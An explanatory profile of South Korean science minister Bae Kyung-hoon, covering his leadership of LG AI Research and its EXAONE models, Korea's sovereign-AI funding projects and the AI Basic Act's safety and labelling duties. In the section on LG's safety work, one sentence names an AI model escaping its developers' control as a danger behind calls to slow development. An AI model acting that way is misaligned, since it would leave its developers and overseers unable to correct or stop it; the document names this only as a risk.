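# Bae Kyung-hoon: South Korea's AI minister on sovereign AI, safety rules and the pace of development

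## From LG AI Research to the cabinet

Bae Kyung-hoon (born 1976) is a South Korean AI researcher and former executive who has been the country's Minister of Science and ICT since July 2025 and a Deputy Prime Minister since October of that year. Before joining the government, he spent four and a half years running LG AI Research, the LG industrial group's laboratory, where his teams built a family of large language models called EXAONE. His ministry now funds Korean companies to build AI models, helps supply the computing they need, and carries out the AI Basic Act, Korea's general AI law. He therefore has a large say in both how fast Korea develops AI and what safety duties its developers carry. He does not accept that those duties should hold back development. In September 2026, as calls to slow down grew in the global AI industry, Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) reported Bae's response in *배경훈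 부총리 "대한민국 AI 시계 늦추지 않겠다"…'속도책임' 제시*. Bae said Korea must keep its pace and strengthen its safeguards as the risks grow, an approach he calls "speed responsibility".

### Engineer and laboratory head

Bae's field is computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with interpreting images. He took a first degree in electronic engineering and physics at Kwangwoon University in Seoul and stayed there for a master's and a doctorate in computer vision, according to his official CV, reproduced by Austria's science ministry (BMBWF, 2026). He also has an MBA from Columbia Southern University in the United States.

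Bae joined Samsung Thales, a joint venture between Samsung Techwin and the French firm Thales, as a research engineer in 2006. He moved to the mobile carrier SK Telecom in 2011 and to LG in 2016. At LG he worked at the group's economic research institute, then ran AI work at its carrier LG Uplus and at its research campus, LG Sciencepark. When LG founded LG AI Research in December 2020 as the whole group's AI think tank, Bae became its first head.

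### EXAONE

EXAONE is a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses. For example, the group's screen maker, LG Display, trained a model further on some 300,000 internal documents so that staff could ask it about product quality and production processes, according to LG's press release *국내 최초 오픈소스 AI '엑사원(EXAONE) 3.0' 공개* (2024). Developers measure the size of such models in parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Training and running the large ones takes GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. LG used Nvidia's H100 for EXAONE 3.0.

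LG announced EXAONE 1.0 in December 2021 and EXAONE 2.0 in July 2023, and kept both for its own companies and selected customers. It changed course on 7 August 2024, when it put a version of EXAONE 3.0 with 7.8 billion parameters online. LG said this was about 3% of the size of its first giant model, which implies that the earlier model had between 220 and 310 billion parameters. LG promoted the reduction in size, claiming that EXAONE 3.0 cost 72% less to run than EXAONE 2.0 and ranked first at the time among models of its size on 13 benchmarks.

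EXAONE 3.0 was an open-weight release, although LG called it "open source". Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, subject to the licence its maker sets. LG AI Research's technical report, *EXAONE 3.0 7.8B Instruction Tuned Language Model* (2024), prints the licence in full, and it allows only non-commercial use. Maginative complained in *LG Releases EXAONE 3.0* that this "severely constrains" what people could do with the model, and contrasted it with Llama 3.1, the open-weight model Meta had released shortly before. The complaint is fair, because a start-up could not build a product on EXAONE 3.0 without LG's permission, although a university could study it.

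Bae explained the decision in LG AI Research's *Toward Expert AI*, an essay he signed as president of the laboratory. He wrote that there had been concerns about giving away technical and business advantages by opening a model LG had used only internally, but that AI was advancing so rapidly that releasing the current model could benefit the wider AI ecosystem. LG presumably also had less to lose by releasing a model that would soon be out of date. Bae added that companies wanting to use EXAONE commercially were welcome to become LG's partners. In the press release, he also said that opening the model would add to Korea's national competitiveness in AI, an argument close to the one he makes as a minister.

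In the same essay, Bae described what he then saw as the purpose of AI. He called it "expert AI", meaning systems that let a generalist work at an expert's level and an expert work at a higher one. He argued that industry needed specialised performance at an affordable price, and that until recently most people had wrongly put general-purpose AI first. His aim then was modest compared with that of his ministry, which now funds very large general models.

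LG released more models while he was in charge. LG (2024) announced EXAONE 3.5 on 9 December 2024. Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, lists it in three sizes from 2.4 to 32 billion parameters, again under a non-commercial licence. EXAONE Deep, a model for step-by-step reasoning, came in March 2025. LG did little to loosen the licence terms. A later version, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *EXAONE AI Model 1.2 NC* reproduces, lets users modify the model only for research and education, and requires them to put "EXAONE" at the start of the modified model's name.

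The big jump in model size came after Bae had left LG for the government. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 236 billion parameters, thirty times the size of the one LG released openly in 2024. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that splits much of the network into parts and uses only a few of them at each step, so only 23 billion parameters are active at a time. LG built it for a competition run by Bae's ministry, which has led to an accusation that he has a conflict of interest.

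Its successor, K-EXAONE 2.0, is the current flagship. LG AI Research released it on 31 July 2026 with 750 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at a time, and replaced its own licence with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use the model commercially. This removes the legal barrier that Maginative had complained about, but there is now a practical one. The setup instructions on the model's download page, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, are for sixteen Nvidia H200 GPUs, which few start-ups have.

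LG describes K-EXAONE 2.0 as "frontier-scale", but frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and size alone does not qualify a model. In LG's own published results, K-EXAONE 2.0 trails DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model with about twice as many parameters, on 21 of 24 tests. It trails DeepSeek even on all three tests in the Korean category, where it also scores below Qwen3.5, a Chinese model little more than half its size, though one of those three gaps with Qwen3.5 is very small. LG's press release makes the model look stronger, partly by choosing different rivals for different tests. On a test of using software tools in banking, for instance, it reports K-EXAONE 2.0's score of 14.2 next to two lower ones and leaves out DeepSeek's 25.8.

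K-EXAONE 2.0 clearly leads on safety. It averaged 94.6 on two safety tests, one for Korean and international safety standards and one for geopolitically sensitive topics, while DeepSeek's model averaged 65.2. On the geopolitical test, the first K-EXAONE scored 60.9 and the new model scored 89.5, so LG evidently worked on this area.

Besides language models, the laboratory under Bae built EXAONE Discovery to search for new materials and drug candidates, and EXAONEPath to analyse images of tissue samples for signs of disease. It also created Tilda, an "AI artist" whose images the designer Park Youn-hee turned into clothes for New York Fashion Week in February 2022.

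### Safety work at LG

LG adopted AI ethics principles in 2022, based on five values: humanity, fairness, safety, accountability and transparency. It has since published yearly accountability reports on how it applies them. One practice is the ethical impact assessment, in which staff look for ways a project could harm people and decide what to do about each. The EXAONE 3.0 technical report, which lists Bae among its contributors, includes such an assessment.

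LG red-teamed the same model, deliberately attacking it to find its weak points, and published the failure rates in the technical report. In *EXAONE 3.0*, a post accompanying the release, LG AI Research wrote that the model did well at avoiding sexist and unlawful answers, that other areas needed improvement, and that it was disclosing the results as they were. LG deserves credit for publishing the bad results along with the good ones. But these tests cover what a small chatbot might say to a user, and they have little bearing on the dangers people usually have in mind when they call for a slowdown, such as a very capable model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developers' control. LG had little reason to look for those dangers in a model with 7.8 billion parameters.

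Participants at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 discussed the larger dangers of AI. The summit produced two different company promises on consecutive days, and people easily confuse them.

On 21 May, sixteen companies agreed to the more demanding text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they promised to assess their models' risks at every stage of development and use, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be unacceptable, and explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. The UK government stressed in its press release that a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not reduce the risks enough.

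LG AI Research, which was not one of the sixteen, instead signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024). Fourteen companies announced the pledge on 22 May, and The Korea Times (2024) lists LG among them. The pledge is far more general and covers innovation and inclusion as well as safety. The Jakarta Post's *Leading AI firms pledge responsible tech development* (2024) quotes its signatories' promise to "minimize risks" and reports that they also promised to continue research that promotes responsible development. A company can keep these promises without specifying any risk that would make it stop.

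Two other Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver, signed both texts, so the stricter one was not limited to American and Chinese laboratories. LG's absence from it may not mean much, since the company had yet to release its largest open model of that period, which would be a small one. It still matters for judging Bae's record, because the laboratory he led accepted general duties of responsible conduct but not the specific duty to halt.

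Bae attended the forum where the companies announced the pledge, and in Seoul he also signed an agreement on AI ethics with UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural organisation. According to LG AI Research's *LG and UNESCO to Create an AI Ethics Platform Together*, the two organisations planned to build the platform and hold joint events to publicise UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics. LG AI Research later cited the agreement in a letter answering US senator Mark Warner's questions about the misuse of AI in elections.

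### Nomination and hearing

By then Bae was already advising the state. He became a non-permanent director of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency in 2023 and a member of the National AI Committee in 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, chaired the committee's first meeting that September (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors*, 2024). In 2025 Bae chaired the AI policy cooperation committee of the Korea AI·Software Industry Association, a trade body. His rise, which began under Yoon, continued under a liberal president.

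President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, nominated Bae as science minister on 23 June. Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, said the aim was to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers (Ahn, 2025, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*). Eight days earlier, Lee had picked Ha Jung-woo, head of AI innovation at the internet company Naver, as the first presidential secretary for AI. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, told Ahn that Bae was one of only a handful of people in Korea who could handle a frontier model from start to finish.

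Industry was delighted by Bae's appointment. Cho Joon-hee, president of the software association, hoped for "genuinely industry-based AI policies" at last, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyung Hoon*. Cho was not a neutral judge, because Bae chaired one of the association's committees. People inside the ministry were more surprised than delighted, because the post had usually gone to academics or administrators. Some people also feared that basic science and telecommunications, both core ministry responsibilities, would lose out to AI.

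The National Assembly held Bae's confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025, but a dispute unrelated to him disrupted the first hours. Opposition lawmakers had stuck placards to their laptops to protest the passage of three broadcasting laws, and the committee's chair, Choi Min-hee, suspended the session. It resumed around 1 p.m. and ended shortly after 10 p.m. The Asia Business Daily's *Confirmation Hearing Ends After 9 Hours* reports that Bae said Korea must not rely solely on foreign AI and had to establish its own by the following year. He also promised to repair the damage that the previous government's budget cuts had done to research, and to try to raise research spending from about 4% of GDP to more than 5%, which partly addressed concerns about basic science.

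He leaned towards industry on regulation. He wanted to strictly prevent misuse of AI while keeping the burden on companies small, and suggested postponing the AI Basic Act's fines. But he also said developers should pay "a fair price" for the data they train on, a position many AI companies dislike. He was cautious about Google's request to export high-precision maps of Korea, citing national security, even though the US government was treating the restriction as a trade barrier.

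### In office

Bae took office on 16 July 2025. In his inaugural speech the next day, he promised a national AI computing centre, a new state supercomputer and prompt drafting of the decrees that the AI Basic Act needed before it took effect in January 2026, according to MLex's *New South Korea science minister vows prompt action to bolster AI capabilities* (2025).

Bae also became a Deputy Prime Minister on 1 October 2025, when a government reorganisation attached that title to the post of science minister. He coordinates other ministries' policies on science, technology and AI but has no command over those ministries. This role matters because the ministries for industry, health, defence and education all have their own plans in the field.

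For part of 2026 Bae held a third role, running the National AI Strategy Committee from day to day. The committee, which the president chairs, sets the government's overall AI plan. Its full-time vice chair, Lim Mun-young, resigned in May to stand in a parliamentary by-election. Bae, until then a part-time vice chair, took over Lim's work and led his first steering meeting on 14 May, according to Lee Na-yeon's *배경훈 부총리, 국가AI전략위도 이끈다…컨트롤타워 공백 차단* (이, 2026). The committee cited his expertise and the need for continuity as reasons for the choice.

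The arrangement was still awkward, because for three and a half months the minister with the largest stake in AI policy also ran the body that supervises it. A priority at that first meeting was to check whether each ministry had done what the national AI action plan required of it in the first quarter, and Bae's ministry is one of those with the most to do. The meeting also took up a framework for future AI laws in fields such as defence, medicine and education.

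He still held both roles on 20 July, when he announced plans for a security-focused AI model for the public sector at a press conference marking his first year as minister (Lee Gyu-lee, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, 2026). The double role ended on 31 August 2026, when Ha Jung-woo became the committee's full-time vice chair. Ha promised quick decisions and said he would "boldly remove obstacles on the ground" (Financial News, *Rapid policy decisions, active coordination on key issues*, 2026).

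## Sovereign AI and the national model projects

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission. Bae told a press conference in May 2026 that Korea needs its own capability because "only then can we apply AI in ways that suit our own needs", The Investor reported. Running a foreign model in a Korean data centre keeps Korean data in the country but does not meet this standard, because the foreign company still decides what the model will do and who may use it, and its government can overrule the company.

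Bae is also open to foreign partners, as long as Korea has AI of its own to fall back on. His ministry signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, and later that month Nvidia promised more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and four Korean companies. At the May press conference he also named AMD and Intel as possible partners. In July he said he did not expect Korean services to replace all foreign ones straight away, according to *배경훈 부총리, "프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요"* in the US edition of Herald Business (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026).

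### The argument for it

Bae's case for sovereign AI starts from the risk that a foreign supplier cuts Korea off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare (October 2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Ha Jung-woo cited the withdrawal on the day he became vice chair of the strategy committee and warned that such controls could come back at any time, as Nam (2026) reported in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*. Bae had already compared frontier AI to nuclear weapons in July, calling it a strategic asset that states will want to control, according to Park Soo-hyung of ZDNet Korea.

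The June episode supports Bae's worry more than his remedy. It lasted less than three weeks, and a Korean company that lost Claude could presumably switch to another American model or download a Chinese one. Chinese open-weight models weaken his argument most, because nobody can take back a model that a user has already downloaded. Bae admits that many Korean workplaces use them, and wrote on Facebook on 30 September that Korea should take this seriously, as Seo Hyo-bin reported. But he thinks China is releasing models to gather allies and could stop once it has reached its goal. That is a guess about Chinese policy, but it is reasonable to prepare for the possibility, since the models already downloaded would become outdated.

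He also argues that dependence would harm security and industry. His security example is Anthropic's model Mythos, which he says is a general-purpose model capable enough to find software vulnerabilities. A country without such a model would have to defend its networks against attackers who might have one. In industry, he fears that foreign companies or governments would end up controlling Korean firms. Bae also says that many countries he has visited want AI that does not tie them to the US or China, and he wants Korea to sell them the "full stack" of models, chips, platforms and services.

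Finally, Bae argues that Korea can catch up if it gets enough GPUs, data and talent. This is the least certain part of his case, and relying on Nvidia for those GPUs also limits the independence he wants. The US government could not easily switch off chips already running in Korea, but it could block the next order. Bae's response is to include Korean AI chips in the state's GPU purchases, though his most ambitious project still depends on Nvidia's newest hardware.

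### The foundation-model project

In August 2025 the ministry picked five teams to compete in the Independent AI Foundation Model project. The teams were led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, a company from the games group NCSoft. The ministry supplies them with GPUs, evaluates their models in stages, drops the weakest and concentrates its support on the rest until two remain. Bae says the state did not have enough GPUs for everyone when it designed the project. The aim was a model good enough for public services and Korean industry, not one that would beat the best in the world.

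A team's model must also count as independently built. Teams may use published designs and open-source code, but they have to train the model's parameters from scratch. The rule makes sense because a team that starts from someone else's trained parameters skips the hardest part of the work.

The ministry applied this rule in January 2026, at the end of the first round. It had planned to drop one team but dropped two. It eliminated NC AI for having the lowest total score of the five. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to stay, but its model used a vision encoder with trained parameters from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver argued that the encoder was replaceable and that the core of the model was its own, but the ministry ruled that the model was not independent.

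Whether the ruling was right depends on the project's purpose. If the purpose is to protect Korea from being cut off, the encoder did little harm, since Naver already had the parameters and could run and change them without asking Alibaba. But if it is to enable Korean companies to build every part of a model themselves, Naver had not shown that it could. The ministry chose the second purpose, which meant losing one of the country's most experienced developers. It then opened a place for another team and gave it to Motif Technologies, a start-up.

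Motif was eliminated after one round. On 18 August the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would advance, although Motif's model had the highest score of any Korean model on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of performance from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026) reports in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)* that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' ratings for 25. First and fourth place were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert judgement and 5 on users' ratings, so a team that came first on benchmarks could lose its whole lead by coming last with users.

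Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, said Motif had done strikingly well on global benchmarks but worse than the others on usability, according to Jung Hyun-jung (정, 2026) in *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. Motif accepted the result but appealed nine days later, though it said it would not take part in the third round anyway, Yoo Sun-hee (유, 2026) reported in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*. The ministry had raised usability from 10 points to 15 in the experts' scores. With the users' 25 points, usability counted as much as all the benchmarks combined. But the ministry says the teams had agreed to the change and it had announced the rules beforehand, according to Seo Hyo-bin (서, 2026) in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*.

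I would not call the usability test a mistake, because a model for public services has to be pleasant to use.

Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, wants the ministry to base its evaluation on reproducible figures such as response time and running cost instead of impressions, according to Seo Hyo-bin (서, 2026) in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Lee would also limit the weight of any outside index, because otherwise Korea would be spending public money to raise its ranking on a foreign leaderboard.

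The three remaining teams are competing for two places, and the third evaluation is due in early 2027. Bae has said that rules drawn up a year and a half earlier may no longer suit a field that changes every few months, so the ministry will adjust the criteria with the teams as it goes. He told lawmakers that this round's goal is to come close to the open models used around the world. In his September Facebook post, he wrote that the question should now be how to develop more contenders, not whom to eliminate. Two days later, Ryu confirmed that the ministry would still eliminate one team.

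Bae's ministry supplies GPUs to his former laboratory at LG, sets the scoring rules for the competition and decides whether LG stays in it. Critics call this a conflict of interest, and their concern is reasonable even if he took no part in the scoring. Experts and users award 60 of the 100 points, which gives some protection against bias. But the ministry sets the weights, and Ryu gave only averages and gaps in August, so outsiders cannot work out LG's marks. The usual remedy is for a minister to sell any shares in the company and stay out of decisions about its bid. A public record of both steps would address the criticism better than good results from LG.

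### The frontier project

In May 2026 Bae said Korea should try to build models comparable to the best American and Chinese ones. By July he was arguing that the foundation-model project should keep producing models for government and industry while a separate project aimed for the frontier. He estimated that the frontier project needed about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and that the chips alone would cost 3.5 trillion won. At the time, each foundation-model team had 500 to 750 chips of the previous generation.

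The ministry's budget request in September was about 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion. Seo Hyo-bin (서, 2026) breaks it down in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* as 3.85 trillion for the GPUs, 800 billion for training data and 25 billion for talent. The total is 4.675 trillion, which is why some reports say 4.6 and others 4.7, while officials often say "about 5". The plan also calls for 11 trillion won of private money, bringing the total to roughly 16 trillion.

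Bae first considered giving this work to the two winners of the foundation-model project, but dropped the idea. He explained on 23 October that the older project gave each company about 1,000 GPUs and the new one would give more than 10,000, so he expected the state to be accused of giving too much money to particular companies, Seo Hyo-bin (서, 2026) reported in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. He decided to hold a new open call and have the state buy a stake instead of giving a grant.

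This also partly addresses the conflict-of-interest charge, because LG had a good chance of being one of those two winners. It does less to address concentration. Ryu says companies and experts agreed that Korea could keep up only by concentrating its resources, according to Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026) in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. The winner of the call will therefore still get an enormous advantage, and the ministry is considering an incentive for the two finalists. The stake is still an improvement, because taxpayers would share in any profit.

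Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker from the conservative People Power Party, pressed Bae on the project at two parliamentary audits in October. Park said that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could become a monopoly for a favoured few, and that the government might pressure businesses to contribute. At the first audit, Park also repeated talk of an "AI Daejang-dong", a reference to a property development from President Lee's time as mayor of Seongnam that made huge profits for a few private investors. Lee denies wrongdoing. Bae replied that the foundation-model project was producing results and included many start-ups, according to *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"* (서 and 안, 2026). He pointed to the open call in response to the concern about favouritism.

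Bae was less convincing about records. Park asked who had decided to spend so much, and where the minutes were. Seo Hyo-bin (서, 2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* that Bae said he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the finance authorities, but that it was still at the ideas stage and some minutes were not ready. By the second audit, he was saying that some meetings had no minutes at all and that the ministry had handed over every official record. He would let lawmakers read the draft budget but not keep it, because the finance authorities objected to releasing it. By then the government had already put the request in its budget, so "the ideas stage" was a poor excuse for missing minutes.

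The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions. It gave the ministry 29.7 trillion won, slightly more than the government had requested. This includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and talent to begin work on a top-tier Korean model, according to Park Soo-hyung (박, 2026) in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The Assembly seems to have left the frontier request almost intact, although the rounded figure could hide a small cut. The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party complained that the budget's disputed items had gone to a subcommittee that keeps no transcript, as Cho Jung-hoon (조, 2026) reported in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. The next step is the call for bidders, which Ryu had promised soon after the vote. The ministry had not yet decided whether to set up a special company for the project.

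A larger doubt is whether even 16 trillion won is enough. The 2027 request for all ministries comes to about 16.5 trillion won ($12 billion), while Meta alone planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). Bae therefore greatly overstated Korea's relative spending when he said in May that the government's entire AI budget was about what one big American technology company invests. Ryu concedes that matching the richest American companies is unrealistic, and says the project can aim for something close to China's best models. This goal is more believable than Bae's world-leading model, and such a model would still be useful if China stopped releasing its own.

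The ministry's AI budget rises from 5.1 trillion won in 2026 to 9.4 trillion in 2027, and about half of the 2027 total goes to the frontier project. Another 800 billion won goes to Korean AI chips, data-centre technology and "physical AI", meaning AI that operates robots and machines. Manufacturing is a priority for physical AI because Korea's factories can supply training data and customers. To develop talent, the ministry is expanding AI colleges at the four state science and technology institutes and paying for more scholarships.

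### How close Korea is to the top three

Bae says Korea is on course to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and the rankings already offer evidence for this. Stanford University's AI Index lists eight notable Korean models in 2025, up from one the year before, which puts Korea third behind the US with 59 and China with 35. On the Intelligence Index, the best Korean model scores 47, against 63 for the best American model and 60 for the best Chinese one, so Korea is much further behind China than China is behind the US. Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026) reports these figures in *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*, from a talk by Eom Yeol, who heads the ministry's AI policy office. The score of 47 matches that of Motif's model, so Korea's claim to third place on this measure appears to depend on a model from the team that the ministry eliminated.

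Korea is even weaker in consumer AI apps. About 91% of Koreans who used AI apps in October 2026 used ChatGPT, which had about 18.8 million monthly users there, up 44% from a year earlier. The Claude app grew fifteenfold over the same period and rose from seventh place to second.

Bae plans to launch "AI for All" by the end of 2026. This free public service will run on Korean models and offer a chatbot and personal AI agents, including versions for older people. Three groups, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will provide it. The government has budgeted 250 billion won for 2027, which the ministry says can support 10 million users a day, and plans to keep the service free through 2028. Ahn Se-jun (안, 2026) reports in *'모두의 AI' 써본 배경훈 "美 AI 서비스와 경쟁할 수 있겠다"* that Bae tried it in November and said it was better than he had expected and could compete with American services to some extent. ChatGPT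 also has a free version, so being free will not be enough to win over ChatGPT users.

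## The AI Basic Act's safety and trustworthiness duties

The ministry that funds Korea's AI models also enforces the AI Basic Act, which regulates them. The National Assembly merged nineteen bills into the Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, half a year before Bae became minister. According to Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), the chair of the Assembly's judiciary committee proposed passing the bill first and fixing any unfinished parts by amendment. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, sits on the National AI Strategy Committee and has long argued for changing the Act.

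Lawmakers say 80 to 90% of the Act is about promoting the industry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee's 2026 analysis for the Stimson Center, an American think tank. The rest places duties on "AI business operators", meaning companies and public bodies that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. Those offering generative or high-impact AI must disclose it, developers of the largest models must manage safety risks, and providers of high-impact AI have further duties. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean law does not ban any use of AI outright.

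The Assembly left many of the details to the government. Bae's ministry drafted the enforcement decree, which sets the amount of computing that triggers the safety duty, the permitted ways of labelling and the procedure for confirming that a system is high-impact. Its agencies wrote five guidelines on how the ministry interprets the law. The guidelines are not legally binding, as Eichen notes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, so a court could still rule against a company that followed them.

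### Notice and labelling

A company that offers a product using generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product uses AI. The notice can appear in the terms of service, in a manual or on the screen, and the company need not give one where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal. A company offering generative AI must also mark the system's output.

The rules are strictest for sounds, images and videos that people can hardly tell from real ones. If an app makes realistic pictures of people, the company must label them so that users can clearly recognise them as AI-generated, and a hidden watermark is not enough. For cartoons, the company may use an invisible watermark, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, but it must still tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made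 the cartoon. The ministry is less strict about content that stays inside the app, where a logo on the screen can be enough, than about content that users download or share.

These duties apply only to AI business operators. They don't cover someone who makes a fake picture with the app and posts it online, and that person can crop out the label. Lee gives the example of Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a label on such a picture but would do nothing else for the person in it. Victims have to rely on other Korean laws, which punish people who make sexually explicit deepfakes.

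### Safety duties for the largest models

The safety duty applies only to AI systems that meet three conditions, summarised in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. They must have been trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations on decimal numbers), use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could significantly affect people's safety or basic rights. The threshold is a total for all of training, although the ministry's English press release and the Stimson analysis both mistakenly present it as a speed by adding "per second". California uses the same threshold, while the EU's is a tenth as high.

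The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. Unlike the stricter commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, the Act does not require developers to define a level of risk at which they would stop.

Park writes that no Korean model has reached the threshold. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put two American models, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, at roughly four to five times it.

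LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 is probably far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word in the training data). The model has 37 billion active parameters, so by this report's arithmetic LG would have needed about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If it used 30 trillion, which is an assumption and not LG's figure, the total would be about 6.7 × 10^24 operations, or 7% of the threshold. Later stages of training add to this, but they would have to add fourteen times that total to reach the threshold.

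If each of the frontier project's 10,000 planned GPUs does 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days (again this report's arithmetic). A team with 1,000 such chips, roughly the number Bae has given for each company in the foundation-model project, would need more than three years. So the frontier project could well produce the first Korean model that the safety duty covers, if the winning team spends about four months of its computing on one training run. Bae's ministry would then be regulating a model made by a company in which the state owns a stake.

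The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the Assembly should remove the compute threshold because compute does not reliably predict risk. Park points out that newer models also gain ability from the computing they use while answering, which the threshold does not count. The threshold's advantage is that developers can calculate training compute before training starts. But because a system must meet all three of the decree's conditions, the other two can only exempt models above the threshold and cannot cover a dangerous model below it.

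### High-impact AI

A system counts as high-impact if it could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and works in a field that the law lists. According to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the fields are:

- energy, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- health care and medical devices
- transport
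- the analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations
- judgments that strongly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions
- decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, such as who qualifies for a service
- the assessment of children in school and early education

The government can add fields by decree.

Companies must check for themselves whether their system qualifies, and they can ask the ministry to confirm it. If it does, they need a risk management plan, a user protection plan, human oversight and records of the steps they have taken. They must also be ready to explain the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as this is technically possible. They must "endeavor" to assess the system's effects on basic rights beforehand. They face no penalty for skipping this assessment, but public bodies must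 give priority to products that have had one.

The definition is much narrower in practice than the list suggests. Health care is on the list, but the decree's criteria exclude cases where a human takes part in the final decision, according to Digital Today. The ministry's guideline covers health services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene, and medical devices in the highest risk class. A model that marks possible tumours on scans for a radiologist to check would therefore probably not count, unless it belonged to that class. Even then, its maker would be exempt from some or all of the duties if it complied with the law on digital medical products.

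The last exemption is sensible, since it spares companies from proving the same thing twice. The exclusion for human decisions is harder to defend because it depends on the radiologist really checking each result, and people are least likely to do that when a model is usually right.

Even if the tool counted as high-impact, the patient would gain little. The ministry's guidelines treat the hospital as the "user" whom the developer must inform and protect, and the patient as an "affected person". The Act's general principles give affected people a right to ask for an explanation, but most of the specific duties are owed to users. Park shows the same problem in hiring, where the law protects the company that buys the software, not the job applicant. In the EU, the hospital and the employer would have duties of their own. Park thinks the ministry chose its reading to spare the many ordinary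 businesses that use AI, and that this harms the people the law should protect.

The ministry says that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently qualify as high-impact AI, and that the rules are aimed at future risks. For now, the duties on high-impact AI apply to very few companies, and the safety duty applies to no Korean model. The transparency duties are the part of the Act that most Korean AI companies have to deal with.

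### Fines and the AI Safety Institute

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. DLA Piper says the ministry can impose it directly on a company that fails to give advance notice, or on a foreign company that fails to appoint a required representative in Korea. For missing labels, or breaches of the safety and high-impact duties, the ministry must first order the company to correct or suspend what it is doing, and can fine the company only if it disobeys.

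The EU's maximum fine is 35 million euros, compared with 30 million won in Korea. The Korean fine could hurt a small start-up but would be negligible for Google or Samsung. An order to suspend a service is a much stronger threat, although the fine for ignoring one is also capped at 30 million won. Large companies will probably obey such an order mainly to stay on good terms with the government.

The government set up the Korean AI Safety Institute in November 2024, and Article 12 of the Act gives it a legal basis for researching AI risks and working with partners abroad. The institute also led the drafting of the guideline on the safety duty, but it has no power to fine anyone. The minister is responsible for investigations and orders. ITIF wants the Assembly to let the institute test systems already in use, track failures and publish what it finds. This would be a clear improvement, because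 the safety duty now relies heavily on developers' reports about themselves.

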